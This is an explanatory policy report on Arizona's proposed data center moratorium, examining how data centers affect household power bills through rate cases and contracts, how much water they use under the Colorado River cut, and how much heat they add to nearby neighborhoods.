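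### Other heavy water users

Josh Heywood directs Project 48 Arizona, a nonpartisan group that researches economic growth. He asked why lawmakers were targeting data centers but not semiconductor plants and golf courses, which also use a lot of water. "What exactly are we stopping and why," he said to Boan, and asked how much water would be too much. He suggested spending some of the state's tax revenue on water instead.

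Mayes has a partial answer on enforcement. She told Boan that she would use nuisance law against industrial-scale water users that harm their neighbors, "whether that's data centers or other out-of-state corporate entities". Sundareshan's electricity bill also treated factories and data centers alike. The moratorium would apply only to data centers, so it would stop one that used little water but allow a factory that used more. Supporters could point to how fast data centers are growing, but a limit on water use for all large users would better address the complaint about water.

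Heywood's other question, how much is too much, may help Mayes more than him, because nobody in the debate has proposed a figure and she wants a pause so that the state can make a plan. But to persuade people like Heywood, she will have to say what the plan must contain, because otherwise nobody can tell when the pause should end.

### Regulating the harms directly

Kavanagh and Heywood argued that lawmakers could deal with specific problems without stopping construction. Kavanagh wanted rules to make data centers pay their fair share for electricity and conserve water. That is close to what Hobbs wants, which suggests her prediction of a bipartisan bill was realistic.

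Others think that technology and contracts are already solving the problems. William Beard, who works on municipal affairs at the Goldwater Institute, a free-market think tank in Phoenix, told Deseret News that older data centers often cooled their computers by evaporating water, while newer ones recirculate fluid in pipes and lose less than 1% of it. He said water was now more of a past concern in deciding whether to approve a data center. He also pointed to contracts that make a data center pay for all the power it requested, even if it uses less. The institute also objects to data center limits on property-rights grounds.

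Sundareshan replied in the same article that low-water cooling relies more on air, which takes more electricity, and that generating the electricity can use water. A rule that limits only the water used on the site could therefore miss part of the problem, so the rules that opponents of a moratorium prefer would need to cover cooling and power together. Her reply doesn't show that the new systems use as much water overall as the old ones.

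Project Blue, the data center near Tucson, shows that public pressure can change a design without a statewide halt. According to SMART, the sheet metal workers' union, the developers switched from water cooling to air cooling after months of local opposition. This approach has limits, because the change required a long fight and exposed the project to Sundareshan's objection about electricity.

### Investors and construction unions

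The industry's main economic argument is that it needs predictable policy. When Hobbs proposed ending the tax break in January, Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a national trade group, told Axios that the industry "thrives on predictability" and that the change would make Arizona less competitive. A halt with no end date would presumably worry developers far more than losing a tax break, though Mayes could ease that worry by setting an end date.

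Steven Zylstra, an industry leader writing for the Arizona Technology Council, defended a different moratorium, the tax-break freeze, with an argument that Mayes could also use. He called the freeze "an opportunity to replace emotion with thoughtful analysis" and urged data center companies to answer legitimate questions about power and water. In *A data center moratorium isn’t a retreat*, he was reassured that the freeze did not stop construction, so he was not endorsing a halt. Mayes also says that the state should pause and think before it decides how the industry should grow, but the two disagree about what has to stop in the meantime.

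Arizona's construction unions do not seem to have taken a public position on Mayes's proposal, but some have an interest in more building. SMART's Local 359 backed Project Blue, which the union says will be the first project in Tucson built entirely by union labor. The local expected the job to need 50 to 100 sheet metal workers over two years, more workers than it has members in the Tucson area. Democratic legislators who want a moratorium may have to explain it to unions like this one.

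### Where they disagree on the facts

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much say a town should have over what gets built nearby. But Mayes, Hobbs and the opponents of any halt also rely on different answers to several factual questions:

- Do data centers already pay the full cost of the power plants and lines they need? The Corporation Commission thinks existing policies protect other customers. Hobbs and the legislative leaders want stronger guarantees, and Mayes blames data centers for part of the rate increases that utilities are seeking.
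- Has better cooling mostly solved the water problem? Beard thinks so. Sundareshan thinks it moves some of the problem to power plants, and Mayes doubts that Arizona has the water for many more data centers.
- How much do data centers add to the economy after tax breaks? Hobbs values the industry but thinks it no longer needs a subsidy, while the trade groups fear that investment will go elsewhere.
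- How many projects could a moratorium still stop? Kavanagh thinks very few. Mayes hopes to cull the pipeline.
- Could the state write and enforce good rules before developers lock in the next round of projects? Hobbs's approach depends on this, and Mayes wants a halt because she doubts it.

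## Whether data centers raise other customers' power bills

A data center can raise or lower other customers' power bills, depending on how much a utility has to build for it and who pays. So far, data centers have probably caused a small part of Arizona's rate increases, although a data analyst disputes this for the state's largest private utility. The utilities expect much more demand from data centers over the next five years, so recent bills are a weak guide to future ones.

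### How a rate case divides the costs

Private utilities such as Arizona Public Service (APS) have local monopolies, and the Corporation Commission sets their rates through a process called a rate case. KGUN 9's *Arizona Corporation Commission* describes the process, which has eight steps. The utility applies for new rates, and the commission's staff audits the utility's finances. Groups with a direct interest in the case (intervenors) can file evidence and cross-examine witnesses before an administrative law judge. The judge drafts a decision, which the commissioners can change before they vote.

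The commissioners set the total revenue the utility needs, which covers its running costs and a profit on its shareholders' investment. They also divide that total among classes of customers, such as households, small businesses and very large users. Some costs are easy to assign, such as the cost of a power line that serves only one data center. Power plants serve everyone, so regulators split their cost with a formula, often based on how much power each class uses when demand is highest. The choice of formula can shift a lot of money from one class to another. According to a University of Florida explainer, factories, shops and data centers submit proposals, and large data centers can afford to hire experts. In Arizona, a state agency called the Residential Utility Consumer Office (RUCO) argues for households.

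Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year for plants and lines it has already built, and its customers use 10 million megawatt-hours a year. (A megawatt-hour is one megawatt of power supplied for an hour.) A household that uses one megawatt-hour a month then pays $100 a month toward the fixed costs. Now a data center wants 2 million megawatt-hours a year, and the utility has to build more to serve it. The table shows what the household would pay in several cases. The numbers are invented and leave out fuel costs.

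| What happens (invented example) | New fixed costs per year | Household pays per month |
|---|---|---|
| No data center | None | $100 |
| The data center is cheap to serve, and everyone pays the same rate | $140 million | $95 |
| The data center is expensive to serve, and everyone pays the same rate | $320 million | $110 |
| The data center is expensive to serve and pays all the new costs itself | $320 million | $100 |
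| The utility builds for the data center, which never arrives | $320 million | $132 |
| The data center never arrives, but a contract makes its developer pay $240 million a year | $320 million | $108 |

If data centers and households pay a shared rate, the household's bill falls if the new plants and lines cost less per megawatt-hour than the old ones ($70 against $100) and rises if they cost more ($160 against $100). Arizona is probably closer to the expensive case because its utilities have little spare capacity with which to serve new customers cheaply. APS and Salt River Project had reserves of only about 10% at this summer's peaks, below their targets of at least 15% and 16%, according to KJZZ's *Arizona utilities scramble to keep up as data center boom drives rapid* (2026).

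If a data center pays for everything the utility builds for it, households pay what they paid before. They get no discount because the data center contributes nothing toward the older plants and lines it also uses. Sundareshan's planned bill would probably require data centers to cover roughly the cost of what is built for them, and regulators could still ask them to pay more.

Households fare worst if a utility takes on costs to serve a data center that never arrives. Watten, an economist interviewed by Fortune (2026), thought data centers could raise prices this way in the future even if they had not in the past, because the utility would have to spread its fixed costs over less demand than it expected. Large projects do fall through. KJZZ reported in October that La Osa, a proposed data center outside Eloy for which developers wanted 3,000 megawatts, had been rejected. A minimum bill or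 a cancellation fee protects other customers only if it is large enough and the developer can pay it.

The example also leaves out electricity that a utility buys from other companies. If data centers push up the market price, the utility pays more for all the electricity it buys on the market, including what it buys for households. A contract that makes a data center pay for its own power line does not cover that added cost.

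### What is behind the rate increases

APS asked in June 2025 to raise rates by 14.69% overall, which would bring in more than $600 million in extra revenue. The average household could pay about $240 more a year, according to Arizona Capitol Times' *APS rate case kicks off with hours of protest over 14% rate* (2026). The company blamed inflation, equipment prices, and growing demand from hotter weather and data centers. APS spokesperson Ann Porter said in KNAU's *APS* (2026) that overhead wires became 87% more expensive between 2021 and 2025, and some transformers almost 90%. APS would have faced those prices even without data centers in Arizona, though demand from data centers elsewhere may have helped push them up.

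In late November, the judge, Charles Hains, recommended an 11% increase, and the commission will vote on the case on 17 December, according to KJZZ's *Judge recommends 11% increase in APS rate case* (2026). Hains would let shareholders earn a 9.5% return instead of the 10.7% that APS requested. His recommendations may not help households much. RUCO and the Arizona Public Interest Research Group added up the other charges he recommended and got about the same total as under APS's original request, according to KJZZ's *Consumer advocate groups say even an 11% APS rate increase would hit* (2026). The two groups want an increase of 4.68% if APS can adjust its rates every year, or 6.5% if it can't. Mayes argued in March that 3% would be enough.

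Tucson Electric Power (TEP) first asked for a rate increase of about 13%, and on 17 November the commissioners approved about 10% by a vote of 4–1, according to KJZZ's *Corporation Commission approves 10% rate increase for Tucson Electric Power customers* (2026). The average residential bill rose by $12.93 a month on 1 December, to about $150 (*Tucson Electric Power bills going up*). Mayes's office opposed any increase, and its expert had suggested saving customers $148 million a year instead.

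TEP was not serving any data centers in April, according to the Arizona Corporation Commission (2026), so they can't explain much of its increase, beyond whatever the utility has spent preparing for them. This is the clearest evidence that Arizona's power bills would be rising anyway, and it weakens Mayes's claim that data centers are partly responsible for the utilities' rate requests, at least in Tucson. However, figures that Lange cited from before the latest increase show that bills rose 52% over five years at APS, which does serve data centers, and only 10% at TEP. That is consistent with data centers adding to bills, but two utilities are too few to separate their effect from other differences between Phoenix and Tucson.

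Data centers are still a small part of APS's peak demand, but they accounted for about 40% of its growth from 2025 to 2026. Their share of the peak rose from about 5% to 7% as the peak grew by 516 megawatts to 9,164, according to ABC15's *Who pays as U.S. data center boom puts pressure on the power* (2026) and Porter's figure for 2025. This means data centers added about 200 megawatts, though both growth estimates are rough because APS rounded the percentages.

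APS has sought bids for 8,000 megawatts of new capacity by 2031. Of that, 4,500 megawatts are for data centers, about seven times what data centers used at this year's peak. Salt River Project is building to serve 10 new data center customers that it expects to need about 2,000 megawatts. KJZZ reported that these customers could take five to ten years to reach full use, so the utility could have equipment ready long before it sells all the power.

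Requests without contracts are much less reliable. Padgaonkar (2026) wrote in *Who pays for Arizona's AI power boom?* that very large users had asked APS for more than 19,000 megawatts, over twice its peak demand. TEP has 8,000 to 10,000 megawatts of speculative projects in its queue. The Corporation Commission's account of its April workshop put APS's peak demand from large customers at about 13,100 megawatts this year, which must be a mistake because it exceeds the peak of the utility's whole system.

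### Do Arizona's data centers pay their own way?

The Arizona Corporation Commission's argument about how data centers affect other customers' bills rests on tariffs, which are standard price schedules, and energy supply agreements, which are contracts with individual customers. Everyone at the April workshop, including the data center industry, agreed that large users should pay the costs they cause, according to the commission's *Chairman Myers* (2026). Chairman Nick Myers said data centers could even help lower rates if the contracts were right. Participants also agreed that Arizona needed new policies or improvements to existing ones. The commission discussed a standard tariff for all large customers alongside individual contracts, and Commissioner Kevin Thompson wanted another workshop to consider connection fees.

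Some data centers clearly pay many of their own costs. Bruno Berti, the chief technology officer of NTT Global Data Centers, told ABC15 that the company had paid for all the infrastructure and transmission for its site in Mesa. That is good evidence that the company paid for the equipment connecting the site to the grid, but it doesn't show whether the company pays its full share of the cost of power plants or of the electricity its utility buys from others.

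APS wants to raise rates for its largest customers by 45%, which its website says would make data center rates "match the true cost to serve them". If data centers need a much larger increase than other customers to cover that cost, their current rates are probably too low. APS could answer that costs have risen since it last set rates, and that rate cases are meant to correct for this. But until new rates take effect, other customers or shareholders have to cover the difference.

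In an analysis sent to the commission on 2 October, Padgaonkar, a data analyst, attributed nearly all of APS's recent growth in demand to about 100 data centers and other large industrial users. He said APS had bought more outside power to meet that demand and had spread the cost over all its customers, so the large users may have underpaid by $600 million, according to KJZZ's *Data analyst says APS is shifting data center energy costs to others* (2026). (This is separate from the $600 million in new revenue that APS wants.) On 9 October, Mayes asked the commission to investigate.

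APS called such claims misleading and said households were not paying for data centers' power. The commission said that it disagreed with the analysis, that Padgaonkar could have joined the rate case but didn't, and that its staff and 23 intervenors were already auditing APS's spending. Neither response identifies an error in the calculation. Mayes was right to ask APS to show one, since the company has the advantage of holding the records.

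Padgaonkar's public argument has gaps too. In March he pointed out that households' average rates rose 11.2% from 2023 to 2025, nearly twice as much as businesses' rates, even though household electricity use had stayed about flat while commercial use rose 17.4%. These figures don't prove that households subsidized data centers, because homes need far more neighborhood wires and transformers per unit of electricity, and the prices of that equipment are the ones that rose so sharply. His $600 million also includes industrial users that a data center moratorium would not affect. His figures are still a reason for an audit.

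### The Project Blue contract

The most contested contract is for the $3.6 billion Project Blue. In December 2025, the commission approved an agreement for TEP to supply it with 286 megawatts. The commission's staff had found that the agreement would not shift costs to other customers and might lower fixed costs for most households, according to KGUN 9's *ACC lets TEP energy supply agreement with Beale Infrastructure stand*. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, must pay minimum bills and a penalty if it ends the contract early, and both obligations are backed by financial security.

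Mayes asked for a rehearing in January 2026 (Plautz, 2026, *Arizona AG escalates data center fight over power prices*). She wanted a full hearing at which the state and the City of Tucson could question witnesses under oath. The commission did not act within 20 days, so her request failed automatically. The Arizona Attorney General's Office announced that she then appealed to Maricopa County Superior Court, arguing that only the commission can set rates. The court does not seem to have ruled yet, and the contract stands for now.

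Mayes could win that appeal without showing that the rate is too low, and the commission could then approve the same numbers itself. Her complaint about secrecy bears more directly on bills. Much of the contract is redacted, so outsiders can't check whether the minimum payments would cover the cost of what TEP builds. Brookings says confidential contracts generally make it hard to tell what share of the costs the public pays.

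### Studies of other states

The most prominent recent evidence that households pay for data centers is a study that Cornell University researchers published in *Nature Energy* in November. It covered four large US grids from 2020 to 2025 and about 4,000 existing and proposed data centers. Kantra's *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs* lists northern Virginia, Dallas–Fort Worth, the Midwest and the southern San Francisco Bay Area among the areas studied.

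CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* reported that infrastructure spending on the four grids rose from $2 billion in 2020 to $34.2 billion in 2025. The researchers attributed $8.25 billion of the 2025 spending to data centers, which paid $3.12 billion of it, or 38%. Other customers paid the remaining $5.13 billion. Households were responsible for just under $3.5 billion but paid more than $16 billion.

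On these figures, households paid at least $12.5 billion more than the costs they caused. Even if households covered everything that data centers left unpaid, more than $7 billion of the excess came from other users or other causes. So the study is good evidence that data centers underpaid, but not that they were the main reason households overpaid.

The study also estimated that data centers had raised wholesale electricity prices in 2025 by almost 20% in the southern Bay Area, nearly 17% around Dallas and 15% in Virginia. New York had no clear increase. Household bills rose by less because they also cover wires and other costs. The share of households spending more than 6% of their income on energy grew 76% more in rural areas than in cities. CBS News described the 76% as a difference in cost increases, but Kantra's more specific description is probably right.

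The wholesale price effect should be weaker in Arizona, because its utilities own many of the plants that supply them and buy only part of their power. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 371 announced data centers in Texas would add 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour to household costs in one representative case, with 68% of that coming from wholesale prices. Building new gas plants near the data centers cut the increase to 0.92 cents. A household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $9 more with the new plants, compared with $16 more without them. The estimate is for Texas, but it suggests that Arizona should watch how much power APS buys from others, which was Padgaonkar's complaint.

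Some regions also have markets in which utilities pay power plants a reservation fee that depends on forecasts of future demand. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) argues that such differences explain why data center growth raises bills in some places and not in others. Arizona doesn't have a market like that, so speculative requests from data centers can't raise bills there in that way. Bills could still rise if a utility believed the requests and built to meet them.

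The Cornell finding about who pays for new infrastructure is more relevant. The formulas the researchers criticized divide costs according to past electricity use, and a data center that hasn't opened has no past use. Arizona could have a similar problem. For a century, the commission has told utilities to base rates on data that is typically three or four years old, according to energy analyst Paul Walker, whose clients include APS. Whether households lose from this depends on how quickly the commission updates both the costs and each customer group's share of them.

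Other researchers have found small effects, or even savings. EPRI (2026), a research institute funded largely by utilities, found that data centers had modestly lowered average retail rates. However, that average could fall while households paid more if large users got most of the benefit. A working paper from Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania examined 385 data centers and 42 utilities and estimated that the data centers had added $1.70 per megawatt-hour to residential prices, about 4% of the rise from 2020 to 2025, according to Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*. The effect was smaller where utilities had experience with large industrial customers, so it may be smaller in Arizona.

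But these estimates cover past data centers, which were often built on grids with spare capacity. NRDC's *AI Should Pull Its Own (Electric) Weight, and a Little Bit of* argues that data centers differ from ordinary growth because of how much electricity they use and how fast they arrive. APS's forecast for 2031 is an example. The low estimates support the view that data centers have not caused most of the recent increases, but they offer little reassurance about the next five years.

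### Who could change the rules

The Corporation Commission has the most direct power over what APS and TEP customers pay. On 4 January, Pratte and Hill will replace Myers and Thompson, which will narrow the Republican majority to 3–2. The current members will decide the APS case before then. The new members could revisit that case or the TEP case if a third commissioner votes with them.

The most likely third vote is Lea Márquez Peterson, the only Republican who voted against TEP's increase. She objected mainly to formula rates, which let a utility adjust its rates every year without a full rate case. Pratte and Hill also oppose them, according to KJZZ's *Solar group asks for delay ahead of Tucson Electric Power rate case* (2026). On data centers, Márquez Peterson told Howland that the commission had said for years that growth must pay for growth, and that customers were now "asking for proof"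 (*Arizona’s longest-tenured utility commissioner on large loads, affordability and Western markets*, 2026). That is close to Mayes's argument, but Márquez Peterson has not promised to support the investigation Mayes wants.

Under formula rates, someone has to check each year which customers caused the new costs. The commission's majority says yearly reviews prevent sudden large increases. The reviews could also update a new data center's share of costs sooner. But RUCO's director, Cynthia Zwick, said the office could not verify the accuracy of the first yearly filing from UNS Gas, which has the same parent company as TEP. If RUCO has the same problem with APS, households could pay part of a data center's costs before anyone notices.

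None of these votes would apply to Salt River Project, which has its own elected board. A Salt River Project customer and an APS customer next door therefore depend on different officials to protect them from the same kind of cost. The legislature can write a rule for both utilities, as the 2026 bills tried to do.

### What a moratorium would add

A moratorium would not lower anyone's current bill, because it would not make wires cheaper or reduce shareholders' returns, and existing data centers would keep paying what they pay now. A cost-allocation rule could apply to existing data centers as well as new ones, which is a large advantage if Padgaonkar is even partly right.

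A moratorium could do more about costs that are hard to assign to particular customers. If new data centers make APS buy more electricity at higher prices, regulators can charge them for the extra electricity, but it is much harder to charge them for the price increase on the electricity everyone else uses. Fewer new data centers would put less upward pressure on prices and give utilities time to rebuild their reserves. The benefit would be smaller if developers moved to neighboring states and bought power in the same Western market.

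A halt would also keep utilities from building for new projects that might never open. But if the state stopped projects already under way, other customers could end up paying for unused equipment. Salt River Project, for example, is building for 10 data centers. Whether a developer still had to pay after the state stopped its project would depend on the contract. A halt limited to new approvals would avoid most of this risk, but it would let more data centers go ahead.

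Lawmakers worried mainly about bills have narrower options than a moratorium. They could stop utilities from signing new contracts with large customers until the commission adopts a standard tariff, or require the contracts to be public. They could also make data centers use less power when demand peaks. The Cornell researchers found that cutting back for 22 hours a year could reduce the need for costly grid upgrades. Rules like these would probably do more to limit household bills than a moratorium would, provided someone enforces them before the utilities start building.

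## How much water data centers use, and how much heat they add

Data centers can often use less electricity by evaporating more water, but Arizona's water supply is about to shrink. On 1 January 2027, a federal decision will cut the state's Colorado River supply by 27%, or 760,000 acre-feet a year. (An acre-foot is 325,851 gallons, enough for about three Phoenix-area homes for a year.) According to the best-known estimate, Phoenix-area data centers currently use about 10,000 acre-feet a year, including the water used by the power plants that supply them. Data centers therefore contribute little to Arizona's present shortage. But their use could grow quickly, and even one data center could strain a small rural water supply.

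### Evaporative, dry and closed-loop cooling

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, which its cooling system has to remove. Evaporative cooling does this by turning water into vapor, so the data center must constantly replace the water. Dry cooling, or air cooling, uses fans and chillers to move the heat into the outside air. It needs almost no water but uses more electricity than evaporative cooling.

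A closed loop is a sealed set of pipes that recirculates liquid past the computer chips to carry away their heat. The liquid is then cooled by either evaporative or dry cooling, so a developer who promises a closed loop may still use evaporative cooling, which consumes water. Google's data center east of Phoenix combines a closed loop with air-based chillers, according to Axios. Commissioner Kevin Thompson said Google had first proposed evaporative cooling, and that many or even all Arizona data centers were now switching to methods that use less water.

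How much water a data center uses on site depends heavily on its cooling method. A large data center with evaporative cooling can use as much as 4 million gallons a day, according to The Arizona Republic's *Data centers guzzle Arizona's water and power. We calculated how much* (2026). Some owners of air-cooled, closed-loop data centers claim to use less than 10 million gallons a year, an amount the evaporative one could use in two and a half days.

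Dry cooling uses more electricity than evaporative cooling. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) cites a technology company's new campuses in Louisiana, where evaporative cooling reduces electricity demand at the summer peak by 25–35% compared with dry cooling. Using dry cooling instead would raise peak demand by about a third to a half. The figure could be different in Arizona, where summers are hotter and the air is drier.

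Generating that extra electricity can also take water, because many power plants make steam and then cool it with more water. Ceres, a nonprofit that advises investors on sustainability, found that 78% of the electricity it studied came from plants that use water, according to Maven's Notebook's *Water Behind the Watts* (2026). How much water these plants use is less certain. Latitude Media noted that only 194 of the more than 1,400 plants in the study had reported their water use, and Ceres estimated the rest from the type of plant.

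### The Colorado River cut

The seven states that share the Colorado River tried for years to agree on how to use less of its water, but failed. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum then signed a federal plan on 21 August 2026, ten days before Mayes called for a moratorium. Arizona will lose 760,000 acre-feet a year in 2027 and 2028, California 440,000 and Nevada 50,000, provided the three states carry out a sharing agreement they proposed (Department of the Interior, *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations*, 2026). That would leave Arizona with 2.04 million acre-feet a year, according to Maven's Notebook (2026).

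Mayes's "almost 30 percent" is rounded up from 27%, and much of that cut was already in place. Arizona was giving up 512,000 acre-feet in 2026, according to ABC15's *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%*, so its 2027 allocation will be about 11% smaller than in 2026.

Most of the loss falls on the Central Arizona Project, a 336-mile system of canals and pumps that carries river water to the Phoenix and Tucson areas. Its rights are junior to most others on the river, so it loses water first. Tom Buschatzke, the state's water director, also expects cuts for some cities and farms along the river that have the same low priority, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona faces 30% Colorado River water cut in new federal plan*. Most non-tribal farms on the canal have little canal water left to lose, because the project stopped most of their deliveries in 2022, The San Juan Daily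 Star reported.

Canal contracts for cities and industry will shrink by 20%, according to *Colorado River's New Plan Buys Arizona Time, but It's Not a Solution*, a post by AMWUA, an association of Phoenix-area cities. Gilbert, a suburb southeast of Phoenix, gets about 41% of its water from the Colorado River, so it will lose roughly 8% of its total supply. Phoenix gets about 40% from the Colorado and 58% from the Salt and Verde rivers, and can also draw on water it has stored underground. The City of Phoenix's *Phoenix Calls for New Federal Funds, Basin-Wide Action Following Colorado River Decision* states that the cut does not require mandatory restrictions on customers, and those customers include any data center that buys its water from the city.

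The cut is more likely to raise residents' water bills than to leave them without water. Texas Public Radio's *Arizona's taps won't run dry, but water bills will go up* (2026) reports that Phoenix spent about $300 million on a pipeline to bring Salt River water to its northern neighborhoods, and that the city's water adviser, Max Wilson, expects many future projects to cost billions. Gilbert's water bills have roughly doubled since 2024, partly to pay for a new treatment plant and wells.

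Closing every data center around Phoenix would offset little more than 1% of the cut, so the cut alone is a weak reason for a moratorium. Possible cuts after 2028 are a better reason, because a data center approved next year would probably still be running when they came. AMWUA interprets the federal modeling as showing that the canal will probably lose at least 40% of its water at some point in the next decade, and it wants cities to prepare for the possibility of no deliveries.

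### Where the 450% figure comes from

Mayes's press release cited "one 2025 analysis" for the claim that data centers' water demand around Phoenix could rise by more than 450%. MacDonald-Evoy identified the analysis as Ceres's. *Drained by Data*, the Ceres report, used research by the firm Bluerisk and covered 124 operating or planned data centers in the Phoenix area.

Ceres estimated that these data centers would use 3.7 billion gallons of water a year for cooling within six years, up from 385 million, according to Phoenix New Times' *Phoenix data center water use could jump 900% in 6 years*. Generating their electricity would use 14.5 billion gallons a year, up from 2.9 billion. The combined total would rise about 450%, from 10,078 acre-feet to nearly 56,000.

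The percentage is large because it is measured from a small starting point. Ten thousand acre-feet is about 0.5% of the river water Arizona will have left after the cut, and 56,000 is less than 3%. Both amounts are even smaller shares of the state's whole supply, which also includes groundwater and other rivers.

The forecast assumes that every planned data center opens, which is unlikely. Sarah Porter, who directs the Kyl Center for Water Policy at Arizona State University, told Phoenix New Times that Ceres had also not allowed for power plants using less water per unit of electricity as utilities add renewable energy. A Ceres spokesperson replied that the report acknowledged efficiency improvements in both power generation and cooling.

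A separate count by The Arizona Republic gives some support to Porter's objection. It found 2.3 gigawatts of data center capacity operating in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, and at least 8.5 gigawatts planned. If all of it opened, capacity would be 4.7 times what it is now. Ceres projects that water use at power plants will grow fivefold, about as fast as capacity, which assumes little shift to cleaner generation. It projects that cooling water use will grow almost tenfold. For both the Republic's count and Ceres's cooling projection to be right, new data centers would have to use more than twice as much cooling water per megawatt as existing ones, but Thompson says the industry is moving toward using less. The two lists of data centers are not identical, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that 56,000 acre-feet is too high.

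Ceres also made a misleading comparison. Its press release, reprinted in Ethical Marketing News' *Water impacts from data centers may expose companies to more risk*, said the water used in future to generate data centers' electricity could supply Scottsdale for more than two years. Ceres had used national averages for household water use. Porter said Scottsdale delivers 32.5 billion gallons a year, so the 14.5 billion gallons in Ceres's comparison would last a little over five months.

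The Ceres baseline could also be too low. Amber Walsh of Bluefield Research, a water market research company, estimated for The Arizona Republic that data centers took about 10,200 acre-feet from local water systems across the state in 2025. Ceres's total is similar, but nearly 90% of it is water for power plants. If Walsh's number is mostly cooling water, data centers are already using several times more water on their sites than Ceres estimated. Walsh said the companies' lack of transparency makes it difficult to draw conclusions.

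### Farms, golf courses, chip factories and homes

Josh Heywood asked why lawmakers were singling out data centers. The table lists several users' water consumption in the same units. The golf course figure is rough and comes from The Arizona Republic's comparison of data centers' current use with that of 20 courses. Porter supplied the farm figure.

| User | Acre-feet a year |
|---|---|
| One Phoenix-area home | 0.3 |
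| One air-cooled, closed-loop data center (owners' claims) | Less than 31 |
| One golf course | About 500 |
| One large data center with evaporative cooling (high end) | About 4,500 |
| Phoenix-area data centers and their power supply, Ceres baseline | 10,078 |
| The same, if every planned data center opens | Almost 56,000 |
| Phoenix-area farms | About 580,000 |

Heywood has a point about current volumes. Farms use more than 50 times as much water as data centers, and would still use 10 times as much if the whole Ceres forecast came true. Someone who wanted to save a lot of water quickly would start with farms. An air-cooled data center uses less water on site than a golf course, but one with evaporative cooling can use as much as nine golf courses.

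Grist's *Arizona's water is drying up. That won't stop its data center rush* (2026) reported that neither chip factories nor data centers had yet caused a major rise in the state's water use, but that both industries were secretive about how much they used. Companies in both industries appear to have limited their impact by using new cooling technology or recycling water.

The best answer to Heywood is the growth of data centers. Kirsten James, who directs Ceres's water program, accepted that other industries also strain the water supply, but thought the "exponential growth" of data centers deserved a closer look. It is also easier to refuse a new user than to take water from an existing one, though that reasoning would justify watching new chip factories just as carefully.

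Porter suggested instead judging data centers by what the community gets in return for the water. She thought a city with a thriving economy would need some data centers, because some industries need servers nearby, but that residents would be less willing to accept those that bring little benefit.

### Why the state total can mislead

Arizona's water comes from separate sources, so a rural town with falling well levels can't easily use water that a farmer near Phoenix saves. A data center using 4,500 acre-feet a year would barely change the state's total water use, but if it pumped all of that from a small groundwater basin, water levels in neighboring wells could drop.

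Ceres estimated that data centers could raise water stress, which compares demand with the available supply, by as much as 32% in parts of the Phoenix area. Porter thought the figures might be too high, partly because Ceres had not fully understood the rules on pumping there.

Those rules date from the 1980 Groundwater Management Act, which heavily regulates pumping in state-designated active management areas, including Phoenix. Outside these and certain farming areas, Arizona does not require users to meter or report the groundwater they pump, according to the Arizona Department of Water Resources (2025). There, the state might not find out how much a data center was pumping until nearby wells ran low. Porter told Axios that Arizona's rules had helped it manage data center growth better than some other states, but that rural areas often had fewer protections.

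For the same reason, people near Willcox care more about their own basin than about any statewide figure, even though SpaceX has promised to use dry cooling there.

### Heat in nearby neighborhoods

Dry cooling saves water by sending hot air outside, which can be a problem in Phoenix. Mayes's press release correctly cited an Arizona State University study that found data centers could raise nearby temperatures by as much as four degrees Fahrenheit. On average, though, the air downwind of the data centers was 1.3 to 1.6 degrees warmer than the air upwind, according to ASU News' *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026).

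David Sailor and two colleagues studied four sites in the Phoenix area, from a 36-megawatt building in Mesa to a 169-megawatt campus in Chandler. Between 18 June and 25 October 2025, they drove cars with temperature sensors around the sites and through nearby neighborhoods. They used several cars to measure the air upwind and downwind at the same time, so a change in the weather could not explain the difference. They could detect the warming no more than a third of a mile away, although Construction Dive reported increases of up to four degrees at that distance.

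The data centers probably caused most of the gap, because their cooling equipment blew out air 14 to 25 degrees hotter than its surroundings. Some of the gap could come from other differences between the streets, such as more pavement on the downwind side.

The study covered only four sites in one warm season, so it can't establish how much data centers heat Phoenix as a whole, or what happens in winter. All four sites relied mainly on air cooling, so it also can't show how much less heat neighbors would feel from an evaporative system. It didn't include anything close to the 6,000 megawatts SpaceX wants. Sailor expects to find larger effects as the team measures in more kinds of weather. He also pointed out that one degree is enough to make a whole neighborhood use more air conditioning, which puts more heat outside.

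Sailor called data centers an important part of society and was not arguing against them. His team wants to use a computer model to test ways to reduce the heat, such as different cooling equipment or a belt of parkland around the site. Cities could require these measures in their permits. If the heat fades within a third of a mile, requiring that much distance between data centers and homes would keep most of it away from residents, though larger campuses might need to be farther away.

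### Alternatives to a moratorium

Hobbs proposed in January that data centers pay a penny for every gallon of water they use. At that price, a data center using 4 million gallons a day would owe $14.6 million a year, and one using 10 million gallons a year would owe $100,000. The fee would give developers a substantial incentive to choose dry cooling, but whether it would persuade them depends on the cost of the extra electricity dry cooling requires.

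The fee would not pay for much new water. It would raise less than $4 million a year if Ceres's estimate of current cooling water is right, or about $33 million if Walsh's estimate is right and refers to cooling water. Phoenix's pipeline alone cost $300 million. The wide range shows how little the state knows about data centers' water use. Charging by the gallon would require measuring that use, but a law that only made data centers report it would provide the same information and would probably be easier to pass.

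Lawmakers could instead ban evaporative cooling, either statewide or only where water is scarcest. This would end the heaviest on-site water use at data centers, but more hot air would reach neighbors, and electricity demand would rise on the hottest afternoons, when Arizona's utilities have the least power to spare. The higher demand would work against Mayes's aim of protecting power as well as water.

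Sundareshan's objection to low-water cooling also applies to a ban, which might not save much water overall. In Ceres's baseline, power plants use seven or eight gallons of water for every gallon that data centers use for cooling. If the region's data centers stopped using water for cooling but needed 14% more electricity as a result, total water use would rise slightly. This calculation probably makes dry cooling look worse than it is, because many data centers in the baseline may already use it, and because solar panels and wind turbines need very little water. A limit on total water use would avoid the problem and let developers decide how to meet the limit. A penny-a-gallon fee on cooling water alone has the same weakness as a ban.

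The state could also offer incentives for data centers designed to put less strain on the desert. Maren Mahoney, who directs Hobbs's resiliency office, told Axios that the three-year tax-break freeze gave Arizona "a little breathing room" to consider them. Such incentives would not influence a developer who was willing to build without them.

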